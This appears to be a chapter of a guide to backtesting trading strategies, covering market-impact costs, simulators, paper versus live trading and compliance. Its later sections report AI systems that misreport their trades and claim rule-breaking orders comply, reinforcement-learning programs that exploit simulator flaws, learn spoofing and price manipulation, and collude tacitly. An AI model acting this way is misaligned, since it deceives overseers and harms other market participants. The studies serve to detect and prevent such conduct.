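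How a backtest should count costs depends on why prices move after a trade. If a fund correctly forecasts a rise and buys before it, some of the measured "impact" would have happened without the trade, so deducting all of it overstates the cost. If impact is mechanical, the fund pays it even when its forecast is worthless.

### What a year of trading costs

We can apply the same numbers to a whole strategy. Suppose it earns 15% a year before costs and trades 20% of its portfolio every trading day, an annual turnover of 50.4 times the portfolio. Spread and fees cost 10 basis points of the value traded, which reduces the return by 5.0 percentage points a year at any fund size. Daily volatility is 2%, $Y$ is one, and the average impact is two thirds of the final impact.

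To convert order sizes into dollars, suppose also that the fund trades 20 stocks a day in equal amounts and that each stock has a daily trading volume of $100 million. Each order is then 1% of the portfolio.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Portfolio | Average impact | Impact cost per year | Net return | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $25 million | 6.7 basis points | 3.4% | 6.6% | $1.7 million |
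| 1% | $100 million | 13.3 basis points | 6.7% | 3.2% | $3.2 million |
| 2.2% | $220 million | 19.8 basis points | 10.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 4% | $400 million | 26.7 basis points | 13.4% | −3.5% | −$13.9 million |

A backtest with the flat charge alone would report a net return of 10% in every row.

The strategy's capacity is therefore $220 million, but its total profit is highest at about $98 million. Profit is the portfolio $A$ times a return that falls with $\sqrt{A}$, and this product is largest at four ninths of capacity. Above that size, each extra dollar costs the existing investors more than it earns, though a manager who charges a percentage of assets may still want to accept it.

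Capacity is very sensitive to the assumptions. It falls with the square of the impact constant, so raising the constant from 1 to 1.3 cuts the break-even order from 2.2% of daily volume to 1.3%. An error in the gross return matters even more. If hindsight or overfitting has inflated the backtested return from 10% to 15%, the true break-even order is 0.55% of daily volume, a quarter of the 2.2% estimate.

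Slower trading raises capacity. If the strategy could earn the same 15% with half the turnover, by sending orders of the same size half as often, it would break even with orders of nearly 14% of daily volume, six times the original capacity. Orders that large are rare in the Tokyo data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the increase shows why the cost-aware model of Jensen and colleagues moved toward slower signals.

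Published capacity figures rest on similar calculations. Singha, Aguilera-Toste and Lahiri (2025), in *Forecast-to-Fill*, estimate that a trend-following strategy in gold futures could manage up to about $1 billion. They write the strategy's growth rate as a function of its size $L$:

$$g(L) \approx \mu L - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 L^2 - nkL - \gamma\,(nL)^{3/2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the return and volatility at a size of one, $n$ is the number of round trips (a purchase and a sale) per day, $k$ is the spread and fees per round trip, and $\gamma$ is the strength of impact. The exponent is 3/2 because the cost per dollar grows with the square root of size and the strategy pays it on every dollar. Singha and colleagues assumed a value for $\gamma$ rather than measuring it. The average position was also only 3.3% of the fund, so a $1 billion fund would have held about $33 million of gold.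 The method is useful, but the $1 billion figure depends on its inputs.

### Four kinds of simulator

Simulators differ in how much of this they include.

| Simulator | How it prices an order | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | The same percentage of the value traded for every order | Order size, delay, unfilled orders |
| Cost that grows with size | A formula with order size, volume and volatility | The queue, and the state of the book at that moment |
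| Order-book replay | Fills against recorded offers | Other traders' response to the order |
| Reactive market | Fills against simulated traders who respond | Whatever the simulated traders do wrongly |

With a fixed cost $c$, the net return for a day is the gross return minus $c$ times the turnover. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) uses this formula with charges of 0, 10 and 25 basis points to show how sensitive a strategy is to costs. For the strategy above, charges of 10 and 25 basis points would cost 5.0% and 12.6% a year. Dividing its 15% gross return by its turnover of 50.4 gives a break-even cost of about 30 basis points per trade. Readers can make this check for any paper that reports gross return and turnover.

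TradeArena, a testing system for trading agents, uses a cost that grows with size. In the version that Xue used to compare execution assumptions, an order pays

$$\frac{\text{spread}}{2} + s_0 + \kappa\,\frac{q}{V} + \lambda v$$

as a fraction of the closing price. $s_0$ is a basic slippage of 2 basis points, $q/V$ the order's share of the volume in the price bar, and $v$ the bar's range from high to low divided by its close. The simulator also delays orders, and it cancels any part of an order above 5% of the bar's volume.

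The impact term is linear, with a default $\kappa$ of 0.15. With daily bars and 2% volatility, it gives an impact of 1.5 basis points for an order of 0.1% of volume, compared with an average of about 4 under the square-root law. For an order of 5% of volume, it gives 75 basis points, compared with about 30. The linear formula therefore understates the cost of small orders and overstates the cost of very large ones.

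The effect of market impact and volume limits depends on account size. With $100,000, the strategies never held more than about 350 shares of an asset that traded around a million per bar, so impact stayed well below one basis point and no order reached the volume limit. When Xue repeated the test of the rule-based strategies with $30 million, the limit cut between 33% and 95% of fills. Many published backtests start with around $100,000 or $1 million, so they provide almost no evidence of how much money a strategy can handle, even when the simulator has an impact formula.

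Order-book replay, which the bitcoin simulator RL-Exec uses, also captures the spread and depth at the moment of trading, including how the spread widens and depth shrinks in a panic.

Reactive markets replace the recording with simulated participants. Some generate orders from a statistical or neural model of order flow, and others, such as StockAgent and TwinMarket, use language models to simulate investors. Reactive markets are the only kind in which an order can change what others do next, but the response is only as realistic as the model that generates it. Xu and colleagues say such simulators need calibration against real executions of the relevant size, and Yao and Zheng note that it is unclear how closely StockAgent's costs match real ones. A reasonable minimum test is to send metaorders of many sizes into the simulator and check whether the average impact follows the square-root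 law, depends little on the schedule, and partly fades after the metaorder ends.

### Why replay misses the response to one's own orders

A recorded order book shows what other traders did on a day when the strategy wasn't trading. Suppose it shows 200 shares for sale at $50.03 every ten seconds from 10:00:00 for the next 17 minutes. A simulated fund can buy all 200 each time and end up with 20,000 shares at $50.03. Its only trading cost is half the spread, or 6 basis points.

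In the recording, those 200 shares may have been the same ones throughout, still on offer because nobody had bought them. If the fund had bought them, the sellers might have offered the next 200 at a higher price, as sellers tend to do, judging by the Tokyo data. Under the square-root law, an order of this size would cost an average of about 13 basis points on top of the spread. The replay leaves out this cost, and more detailed data would not help, because the fund's order was never sent and the market's response to it could not be recorded.

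Researchers can adjust a replay by removing the shares the strategy has bought, or by shifting later prices against it, as RL-Exec does. These adjustments use a formula to add an average market response, so they can't reproduce a particular one, such as market makers noticing a large buyer and withdrawing their offers.

These gaps are especially dangerous for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning program searches for whatever raises its reward, so it tends to exploit simulator flaws that a person designing a trading rule by hand would find only by accident. In the replay above, the program would learn that splitting a large order into small slices eliminates price impact. In live trading, the slices would still move the price, and the program would trade far too much.

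A simulator that models price impact carelessly can also reward a program for pushing up the price of its own holdings. Suppose the program's purchases raise the simulated price and the price stays up. After buying 1% of the daily volume, the program has paid an average of 13 basis points above the starting price, but the simulator values the shares at 20 above. The program earns a reward of 7 basis points and may learn to repeat this. In a real market, the price partly falls back after the purchases, and selling the shares pushes it down further. Deliberately trying to move a price this way can also count as market manipulation, which *Compliance risk: trading rules the simulation does not contain* covers.

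One way to check for such flaws is to test a trained program in a second simulator with different assumptions about fills. If the profit disappears there, it probably came from the first simulator. If the profit remains, the two simulators may still share a mistake.

### Costs in published results

Papers on LLM trading usually describe their costs poorly. Yao and Zheng reviewed 30 studies, could find some treatment of costs or turnover in only 14, and graded all 14 "partial". Xu and colleagues required a stated commission and at least one other cost for the full grade, and no paper received it. MarketSenseAI deducts five basis points per trade. ATLAS states that it leaves out execution costs. TiMi describes fees and safeguards against slippage but does not reconcile net results across its historical, simulated and live tables.

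Nguyen and Pham add that the returns reported for HedgeAgents (405%), FinCon (114%) and ContestTrade (52.8%) all exclude trading costs. They estimate that a system that turns over its whole portfolio every day, at a cost of 10 to 20 basis points per round trip, would lose 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year.

LLM trading systems also incur model fees, which Nguyen and Pham estimate at $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision for a system of seven agents, or about $130 to $500 a year. That is 1% to 5% of a $10,000 account and almost nothing for a $10 million fund. A strategy can therefore lose money in an account so small that model fees exceed its returns, as well as in one so large that market impact does.

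Two experiments compare the same system under different assumptions. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), a rule-based agent in TradeArena traded the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether once a week from May 2021 to May 2026.

| Case | Total return | Maximum drawdown | Rejected orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal fills | 96.5% | 36.5% | 0 |
| Realistic fills, with risk limits | 13.6% | 36.6% | 62 |
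| Realistic fills, without risk limits | 7.5% | 51.0% | 221 |
| Buy and hold, realistic fills | 14.3% | 62.6% | 68 |

With ideal fills, the agent appears to beat buying and holding easily. With realistic fills, it returns slightly less than buying and holding, but its drawdown is much smaller. The returns in the first two rows differ by about 12 percentage points a year, which is too much for spread and fees alone to explain on weekly trades in such liquid assets. Rejected and late orders probably explain more of the gap, because they left the agent with different positions during large moves in the two cryptocurrencies.

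Risk limits, which cap the size of a position, also affect execution. Without them, the simulator filled only 53% of the agent's orders, against 86% with them. The results come from one historical period and from cost settings that Xue chose. On artificial prices, the gap between ideal and realistic fills was much smaller, with returns of 49% and 42%. The 83-point difference therefore shows how much execution assumptions can change a result, but it is a poor estimate of what a real account would lose.

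The other experiment concerns TradingAgents, a system in which language models play analysts, traders and risk managers. Its developers reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on three technology stocks in the first three months of 2024. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction by Ye and colleagues on five stocks over one year, which found a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. They add that readers cannot rebuild the portfolio figure or account for each cost from the published results.

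Costs halved the ratio in the reproduction, from 0.43 to 0.22, but most of the fall from the original figures came before costs, when the test moved to other stocks and a longer period. One year of returns is too short to distinguish either ratio from zero. The difference between them is more reliable because both come from the same trades in the same market. At 15% volatility, it is about three percentage points of return a year. The section *What paper trading can and cannot show* covers measured gaps between intended and executed prices.

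## What paper trading can and cannot show

Paper trading runs a strategy on live market data with simulated money. The program receives prices as they arrive and sends its orders to a simulator at a broker or an exchange, which calculates fills without passing the orders to the market. In a backtest, by contrast, the researcher already has the prices that follow each decision.

Paper trading is easy to confuse with two other tests. Traders use an exchange's test system to check that their software can send, change and cancel orders in the form the exchange requires. Prices there need not follow the real market, so a profit in a test system is not evidence that the strategy works. In a small live pilot, the strategy trades a little real money, so its fills and losses are real.

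### Which premises it tests

Paper trading is a strong check on premise 1, that the test used only information available at the time. A program that decides at 10:00 cannot use that day's closing price, and a language model cannot have memorised tomorrow's news. The simulator can still have a small leak. If a model takes five minutes to decide and the simulator fills its order at the price from before it started, the order gets a price that may no longer exist.

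New data are also out-of-sample data, so an overfitted strategy should lose its apparent advantage in paper trading. Paper trading therefore partly tests premises 2 and 3, on chance and on changing markets. It covers only the market conditions of those weeks, and anyone who paper trades 20 strategies and keeps the best has again chosen partly by luck.

Paper trading is most useful for checking premise 6, that the live system does what the tested one did. A few weeks of it may expose a program that sends an order twice after a dropped connection, a fault that a backtest never exposes because it uses no connection. In *Paper Trading*, the guide to its simulator, the US broker Alpaca recommends paper trading for finding such problems. Its users can run the same code on paper and live by changing only the access key and the server address.

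Paper trading is a weak test of premise 4 (fills). It barely tests premise 5 (permission), because a simulator may reject some invalid orders but regulators don't investigate paper accounts.

### How a simulator fills an order

Alpaca's paper trading simulator compares each order with the best bid and ask across US exchanges. A market order fills at the current quote, and a limit order to buy fills once the best ask falls to the limit. The simulator does not check the order's size against the quantity on offer. In 10% of cases, it fills a random part of the order and then re-evaluates the rest.

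In the earlier example, a fund wanted 20,000 shares when sellers offered 200 at the best ask of $50.03. Alpaca's simulator would usually fill the whole order at that price. Interactive Brokers' *Paper Trading Account* (2021, last updated October 2026) describes a simulator that uses only the best price level. If a market order sent to a particular exchange fills partly, the simulator rejects the remainder. The fund might therefore buy 20,000 shares in Alpaca's simulator but only 200 in Interactive Brokers'.

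Limit orders can look worse in paper trading than they are in live trading. When the fund bid $49.97 instead, it lost an average of 0.4 cents a share, because its order filled every time the price fell but only 40% of the times it rose. Under Alpaca's rule, the order fills only when the price falls, because the best ask never reaches $49.97 otherwise. The simulated loss is then 3 to 5 cents a share, depending on whether the fund pays the new ask or its own limit.

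Alpaca says its simulator omits market impact, price moves during delays, regulatory fees and the cost of borrowing shares, which makes a strategy look better than it is. It also omits dividends and price improvement (a fill better than the quoted price), which makes a strategy that holds shares look worse, so the net error can go either way. A simulated order never reaches other traders, so it cannot move the market however large it is. Interactive Brokers explains in its help page *I received an execution in my Paper Trader account* that it simulates the exchange as well as the trader, and that its simulated fills do not indicate what would happen in the real market.

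Anyone comparing two paper-trading results needs to know what rules each simulation used to fill orders. Researchers often leave these rules out, even in backtests. They specified how orders execute for only 47 of the 80 systems in the core sample of Xia and colleagues.

### Thirty-two methods in three stages

Yu and colleagues measured these gaps most directly, in cryptocurrency experiments with 24 machine-learning methods, two reinforcement-learning programs, three language models and three agent systems built around language models. They trained the models on data from 2021 to 2023, chose the settings on data from 2024 and ran the backtest on data from 2025. The best methods of each type, 14 in all, then traded on paper in the OKX exchange's simulator from 4 June to 21 September 2026. Four of those also traded real money from 24 August to 21 September.

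In the 2025 backtest, the 24 machine-learning methods returned between −1% and 72%, and all but one made money. All eight of the other methods lost money. In paper trading, only two of the eight machine-learning methods that advanced made money, while all six of the other methods did.

Yu and colleagues also ran a backtest over the same months as the paper trading, which helps to separate a changed market from changed fills. The table gives the median return of each group, calculated from their results for the individual methods. (Their text gives −29.9% for the other methods in 2025.)

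| | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June to September 2026 | Paper trading, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-learning methods | 36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
| Six other methods | −30.9% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| Holding bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

Nearly all of the reversal happened between the two backtests, before any order reached the exchange's simulator. For example, MLP, a simple neural network, gained 30% in the 2025 backtest, then lost 46% in the 2026 backtest and 47% in paper trading. Better modelling of fills would not have prevented this failure, which falls under premises 2 and 3. The eight machine-learning methods were the best of 24 in 2025, so some decline would have been likely even if the market had stayed the same.

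Safer limits in paper trading may explain part of the improvement in at least two of the other methods, the language models DeepSeek and Qwen. Yu and colleagues describe the settings as fixed across the stages, but their appendix gives both models ten times leverage in the 2025 backtests. In paper trading, the same models had two times leverage, and no coin could exceed 15% of the account. The rising market probably helped too, and only three of the 14 methods beat bitcoin in paper trading.

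### Backtest and paper over the same months

Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading than in the backtest of the same months, and the average gain across all 14 was about four percentage points. This is weak evidence that paper trading makes strategies look better than they are. Fourteen fair coin tosses give ten or more heads about 9% of the time, and the methods are less independent than coin tosses because they traded many of the same cryptocurrencies in the same weeks.

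The size of the gaps is more informative than their direction. Backtest and paper-trading returns differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points in either direction, and the Sharpe ratios by 0.62. Qwen gained 11% in the backtest and 38% on paper, so the two tests would have led an investor to opposite conclusions about whether it beat bitcoin. XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees, fell from 34% in the backtest to 28% on paper.

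Delays in trading and differences between the intended and executed price do not explain these gaps. Across the 14 methods, the gap in return had almost no correlation with either, although both varied widely between types of method. Machine-learning methods took an average of 19 seconds to turn a decision into a trade, language models 187 seconds and agent systems 523. The price difference was about four times as large for language models as for machine-learning methods, and five times as large for agent systems.

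Language models can also make different decisions when given the same data twice. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. A language model's paper account is a single run, so some of Qwen's 26-point gap may come from different choices rather than different fills.

### Four weeks with real money

Yu and colleagues then traded real money with the four methods that had the highest alpha in paper trading as of 23 August. LSTM is the network with memory described earlier, and TRA switches between several forecasting models depending on the current price pattern. The table compares returns from all three kinds of test over the same four weeks.

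| | Backtest | Paper trading | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| Holding bitcoin | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

Of the four models, only Qwen made money, and all four trailed bitcoin, which gained 11.63%. Three of the four did worse live than in paper trading. All four had negative alpha, so low exposure to a rising market does not fully explain why they trailed bitcoin.

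On average, paper trading results were closer to live results than backtests were on every measure. For returns the improvement was small, with the average gap from the live result falling from 3.2 points for backtests to 2.9 for paper trading. For alpha the gap fell from 59 to 29 points, and for the Sharpe ratio from 1.91 to 0.94. The alpha gaps look large because they are yearly rates, and 29 points a year is only about two points over four weeks.

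Qwen was an exception to the averages. Its backtest came closer than its paper trading to the live return, alpha and Sharpe ratio. The evidence that paper trading matches live results better therefore comes from three machine-learning methods in a single month, and the advantage may not hold for language models.

Paper and live trading differed most clearly in the execution of individual orders. For the four methods, the average gap between the intended and executed price was about six times as large in live trading as on paper. The deviation from the intended order size roughly doubled, while the average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds.

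The ratio is safer to use than the price gap because Yu and colleagues label the live figures as per cent in the text but per thousand in a table. The average of 1.86 could therefore mean 186 basis points or about 19. At bitcoin's volatility in those weeks, the price typically moves about 5 basis points in 47 seconds, so 19 is more believable.

Even the ratio does not measure a cost, because the definition does not separate favorable price differences from unfavorable ones. The LSTM's price gap was more than six times as large in live trading as in paper trading, yet the model lost slightly less money live.

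### How long a test must run

Four weeks, or even four months, reveals little about whether a strategy is profitable. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about $1/\sqrt{y}$ after $y$ years, so a strategy with true Sharpe ratio $S$ stands two standard errors above zero after

$$y = \left(\frac{2}{S}\right)^2$$

years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
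| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 5 months |

These times are optimistic. After four years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only about a 50% chance that its measured ratio will exceed the threshold of two standard errors. It needs about eight years for an 80% chance.

Yang and colleagues paper traded a strategy built with FinRL-X from 26 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, with daily adjustments. It gained 19.8% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.96, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 2.5%. The test lasted less than five months (0.37 years), although they call it six months. Over a period that short, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 1.6, so the strategy's ratio is only about 1.2 standard errors above zero. A strategy with no advantage would have a Sharpe ratio at least this high about one time in nine.

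The Sharpe ratio of 1.96 is also too high. It is the annualised return of 62% divided by the volatility of 32%, and annualising assumes that five good months of compounded gains would continue all year. The usual formula uses the average daily return, which gives a ratio closer to 1.7 before subtracting the risk-free rate. Yang and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant alpha, and they present the session as a test of their software.

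For the four live weeks in the cryptocurrency study, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 3.6. LSTM's live Sharpe ratio of −4.88 is therefore only 1.4 standard errors below zero. Qwen's live alpha was −28%, with a standard error of up to about 115 percentage points. These live results do not prove that the methods lack skill, but they give an investor no reason to believe the methods have any.

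### What a short test measures well

Short tests are much better at measuring frequent events. Suppose a strategy sends 20 orders a day, and each fills an average of 5 basis points worse than intended, with a standard deviation of 20. After four weeks there are 400 orders, and the standard error of the average is $20/\sqrt{400}$, or 1 basis point, if the errors are independent, so the trader can be confident that the cost is real. With a yearly turnover of 50 times the portfolio, it takes 2.5 percentage points off the annual return.

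A paper account can measure delays, rejected orders and differences between the intended and recorded portfolios. It cannot measure the real cost of a fill, because its fills are simulated. To measure that cost, Alpaca suggests trading small amounts of real money. *Order Fill*, a guide to HftBacktest, an open-source tool that replays market data, tells users to test live and then adjust the backtest to match. Small orders still don't show most of the market impact of large ones.

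Paper trading also shows a strategy's volatility quickly. With 94 daily returns, the standard error of volatility is about 7% of its value, or somewhat more if extreme days are common. For the FinRL-X strategy, this gives a volatility of 32%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. The two strategies it combined had volatilities of 28% and 20% in the backtests from 2018 to 2025. The paper account was more volatile than either, even though the S&P 500 fund was calmer during those months than in the backtest. The account also fell 12.2% from its peak after an extreme move in a leveraged product. Investors can learn more from these risk figures than from the Sharpe ratio.

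Another useful check is to run the backtest on the same days after a paper-trading period ends and compare the two trade by trade. Both records contain the same market moves, which mostly cancel out in the comparison, so a few weeks may be enough to find a late data feed or a programming error. If a language model makes the trading decisions, the backtest needs to replay the recorded ones, because the model may choose differently on a second run.

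### Real-time arenas for language models

Several groups now run public contests in which language models trade current markets. The models cannot have memorized the test period, but Wang points out that each trading day happens only once, so a model released next year cannot trade on the days used for today's ranking. In the 26 leaderboard entries that Wang started from, the 95% interval for a single run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, which is what the standard-error rule gives for one year of data.

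The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 runs with real money. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks with $10,000 each. Four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. In a later round, eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests. Together they lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The 32 results come from a few short market periods, so they are not independent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) classes Alpha Arena as a tournament because it publishes profits and losses without the operating data needed to explain them.

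*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February. Over the four weeks when both ran, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, so results on one market were a poor guide to results on the other. The gap may be because the models could search for their own contracts on Polymarket but had to choose from a fixed list on Kalshi, though differences in pricing could also explain it.

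Four newer models joined on 6 March with simulated money. After three days on Kalshi, GPT-5.4 was up 1.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost unchanged, GLM-5 was down 4.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not traded. Their simulated orders always filled, while the exchange often rejected the older models' live orders because nobody would trade at the requested price. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups and consider three days too short for any statistical conclusion, since ordinary market moves could explain a 5% difference.

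*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated money on ten technology stocks in Shanghai. The models made three decisions a day from 2 March to 30 June 2026. Returns ranged from −3.6% to 10.8%, compared with 1.7% for holding equal amounts of all ten stocks. Claude Opus 4.5 came first. Over 82 trading days, the best of 13 independent strategies with no skill would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of about 3 by luck, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill. Orders that passed the rule checks also filled immediately and in full at the current snapshot price.

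The arena's records of individual trades are more useful than its ranking. Liu and colleagues compared what each model reported with its orders, its account and the news available at the time. They examined 1,070 decision points with trades and found that 73% had at least one mistake or claim that the records could not confirm. Most of these gaps concerned the use of evidence. For example, one model cited a company's growing revenue as a reason to buy but ignored the large losses in the same document. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top return, but 68% of its decision points had gaps.

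Some of the errors would matter to anyone supervising a real account. At 25% of its trading points, the model Qwen3 235B described trades that did not match the changes in its account. Claude Haiku 4.5 had gaps in its statements about its positions, costs, profits or cash at 49% of its points. A firm could find such faults within weeks by paper trading, without risking money or having to judge whether the strategy is profitable.

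## Compliance risk: trading rules the simulation does not contain

Most simulators check whether an account can afford a trade but not whether the law permits it. If a strategy earned its simulated profit from trades that an exchange would block or a regulator would punish, premise 5 fails, and cleaner data or more realistic costs will not fix the result. A person who writes a trading rule by hand usually knows what each order is for and roughly what the law says, but a program that learns only from profits has no information about either.

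### The main rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists many of the US rules on algorithmic trading in *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015).

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, usually to mislead other traders. Suppose a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares displays bids for 50,000. Other traders see strong demand and raise their own bids, and the trader sells to them and cancels the large bids. Layering is spoofing with several false orders at different prices. Under FINRA's rules, a firm may publish a quote only if it believes the quote is a genuine bid or offer.

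In a wash trade, the same owner buys and sells to create a false appearance of activity, for example by trading a thinly traded stock back and forth between two accounts. A self-trade happens by accident, when two orders from one firm match. FINRA requires firms to have procedures against a pattern of self-trades by one algorithm or by related ones. It generally accepts self-trades between unrelated strategies as genuine.

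Marking the close means trading near the end of the day to move the closing price. A fund that holds 100,000 shares could buy a few hundred in the last minute and report a higher value for all of them. Many simulated environments also value the account at the close, so a program would earn a reward for doing this if its orders could move the simulated price.

Short-sale rules restrict when and at what price a trader may sell borrowed shares. In the US, once a stock has fallen 10% from the previous day's close, exchanges must block short sales at or below the best bid for the rest of that day and the next. If a stock closed at $50 yesterday and its best bid is now $44, a short seller must wait for a buyer who will pay more than $44. A backtest that sells such stocks short at the bid records trades that could not have happened.

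Position limits cap how much of a contract one trader may hold. If the cap is 5,000 contracts, a backtest that holds 10,000 shows a profit that the trader could not lawfully earn.

Insider-dealing rules forbid trading on important information that is not public. Suppose a bank's trading model reads a shared folder that contains documents about a client's unannounced takeover, and buys the target company's shares. The trade passes every look-ahead check because the bank had the documents at the time.

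### How a program comes to break them

If a learning program's reward is the change in the account's value and the simulator imposes no fines, profit from misleading other traders earns the same reward as profit from forecasting well. The program can learn to mislead them without any concept of deception. Placing a bid, selling shares and cancelling the bid are each lawful, but combining them to mislead other traders is an offence, and the reward does not measure purpose.

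The five-step environment described earlier replays recorded prices, so false orders cannot move them and spoofing earns nothing. A program can learn to manipulate prices only in a simulator where prices respond to its orders. The more realistic simulators that give better cost estimates therefore also let a program learn manipulation. A program can, however, break position limits and short-sale rules in even the simplest simulator.

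### Agents that learned to manipulate prices

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) points out that the earlier study defined the manipulative actions in advance, so the program learned only which conditions made them profitable.

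In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), the program had to discover more on its own. The market contained 1,010 simulated traders, ten of which forecast short-term price moves from the orders in the book. The program could buy, sell, place bids slightly below the market, cancel or refresh them, or do nothing. Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing by scoring sequences of 20 order actions from 0 to 1. The table gives each trader's average results over its simulated test days.

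| Trader | Profit per day | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning program that can only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learning program with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Same, with a penalty in the reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Same, with suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |

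The program that could use all actions scored nearly as high as the rule Byrd wrote to spoof on purpose, though it was rewarded only for profit, less a small charge per order. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suggests came from false orders that filled by accident. The size of the profits depends on the ten order-book traders, who kept responding to large bids however often those bids vanished. Real traders would probably learn to ignore such bids.

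Tsaknaki and colleagues studied a program that had to start and finish with no shares, so on average it could profit only by moving the price. In their simulated market, the lasting effect of an order on the price grew much more slowly than the size of the order. Many small purchases could therefore push the price up further than one large sale pushed it down. After 500 training rounds, the program bought steadily and sold everything at the last step. This earned a small but statistically significant profit when volatility was low or moderate.

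When the simulation used a volatility taken from Microsoft shares, the profit was no longer significant. Even the best strategy calculated with full knowledge of the simulated market made no significant profit there in 1,000 tests, so this result does not prove that manipulation fails in volatile markets. The claim that the program discovered the manipulation also has a problem. The paper's reward formula counts money spent on purchases as income, and the program traded in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed that sign. The steady buying may therefore come more from the formula than from anything the program learned about prices.

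Manipulation can happen through social media posts as well as orders. Ren and colleagues describe a trading program that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social network. The trading program learned to mislead another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

### Language models that break stated rules

A language model can break a trading rule stated in its instructions. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave several models $100,000 in a simulated market and told them the rules, which included daily price limits, a ban on reselling shares bought the same day, and caps on positions. The simulator rejected every order that broke a rule. These made up 8.0% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 11.8% from Kimi K3. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily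 limit. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

These rates would not carry over to an ordinary market, because the researchers added 15% price jumps to test the limits. Astra's rate is low partly because it submitted no orders in about 42% of sessions. More orders were rejected under instructions to trade aggressively than under instructions to be conservative (14.6% against 3.2% for Astra), although the two groups traded on different price paths.

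In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the breaches were self-trades. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in a simulated order book in 12-minute sessions, either buying a fixed quantity or quoting both buying and selling prices. The buying task produced no alerts. When quoting with no controls in place, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions because a new order crossed one of its own that was still in the book. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions. FINRA expects firms to prevent a pattern as frequent as Sonnet's, even if the trades result from carelessness.

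### Algorithms that learn to collude

Competitors collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs can learn this without communicating. In their basic simulation, two programs trade knowing what an asset is worth in each period. A market maker receives their orders mixed with random orders from other traders, called noise. If both programs trade heavily, the price moves close to the true value and little profit remains. If both hold back, each earns more, but either could gain for a while by trading more heavily than the other.

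Each program used Q-learning, which stores an estimated payoff for every action in every situation and updates it after each trade. Dou and colleagues scored the outcome from 0, where each program maximises its own current profit, to 1, where the two act as a perfect cartel. In markets with little noise, the score averaged about 0.75 across 1,000 simulations, which meant profits about 10% above the competitive level.

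When there is little noise, the last price is a fairly good indicator of whether somebody traded too heavily. After a large unexpected price move, both programs traded aggressively for about two periods, which cut everyone's profit, and then returned to holding back. The prospect of this punishment deterred heavy trading. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero.

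With a lot of noise, the programs also traded cautiously, but for a different reason. A program that trades heavily and has bad luck records a low payoff for heavy trading, rarely tries it again, and so never corrects the estimate. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps trading heavily and learns the true payoff. Both programs end up too cautious, which happens to be profitable for both. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

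Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found that programs trained with a more modern learning method punished each other. Two programs each had to sell 100 shares in ten steps, and fast selling by either lowered the price for both. All ten trained pairs had lower costs than competing traders would. When the researchers forced one program to make a larger first sale, the other sold faster, and in every run this cost the first program more than it had gained.

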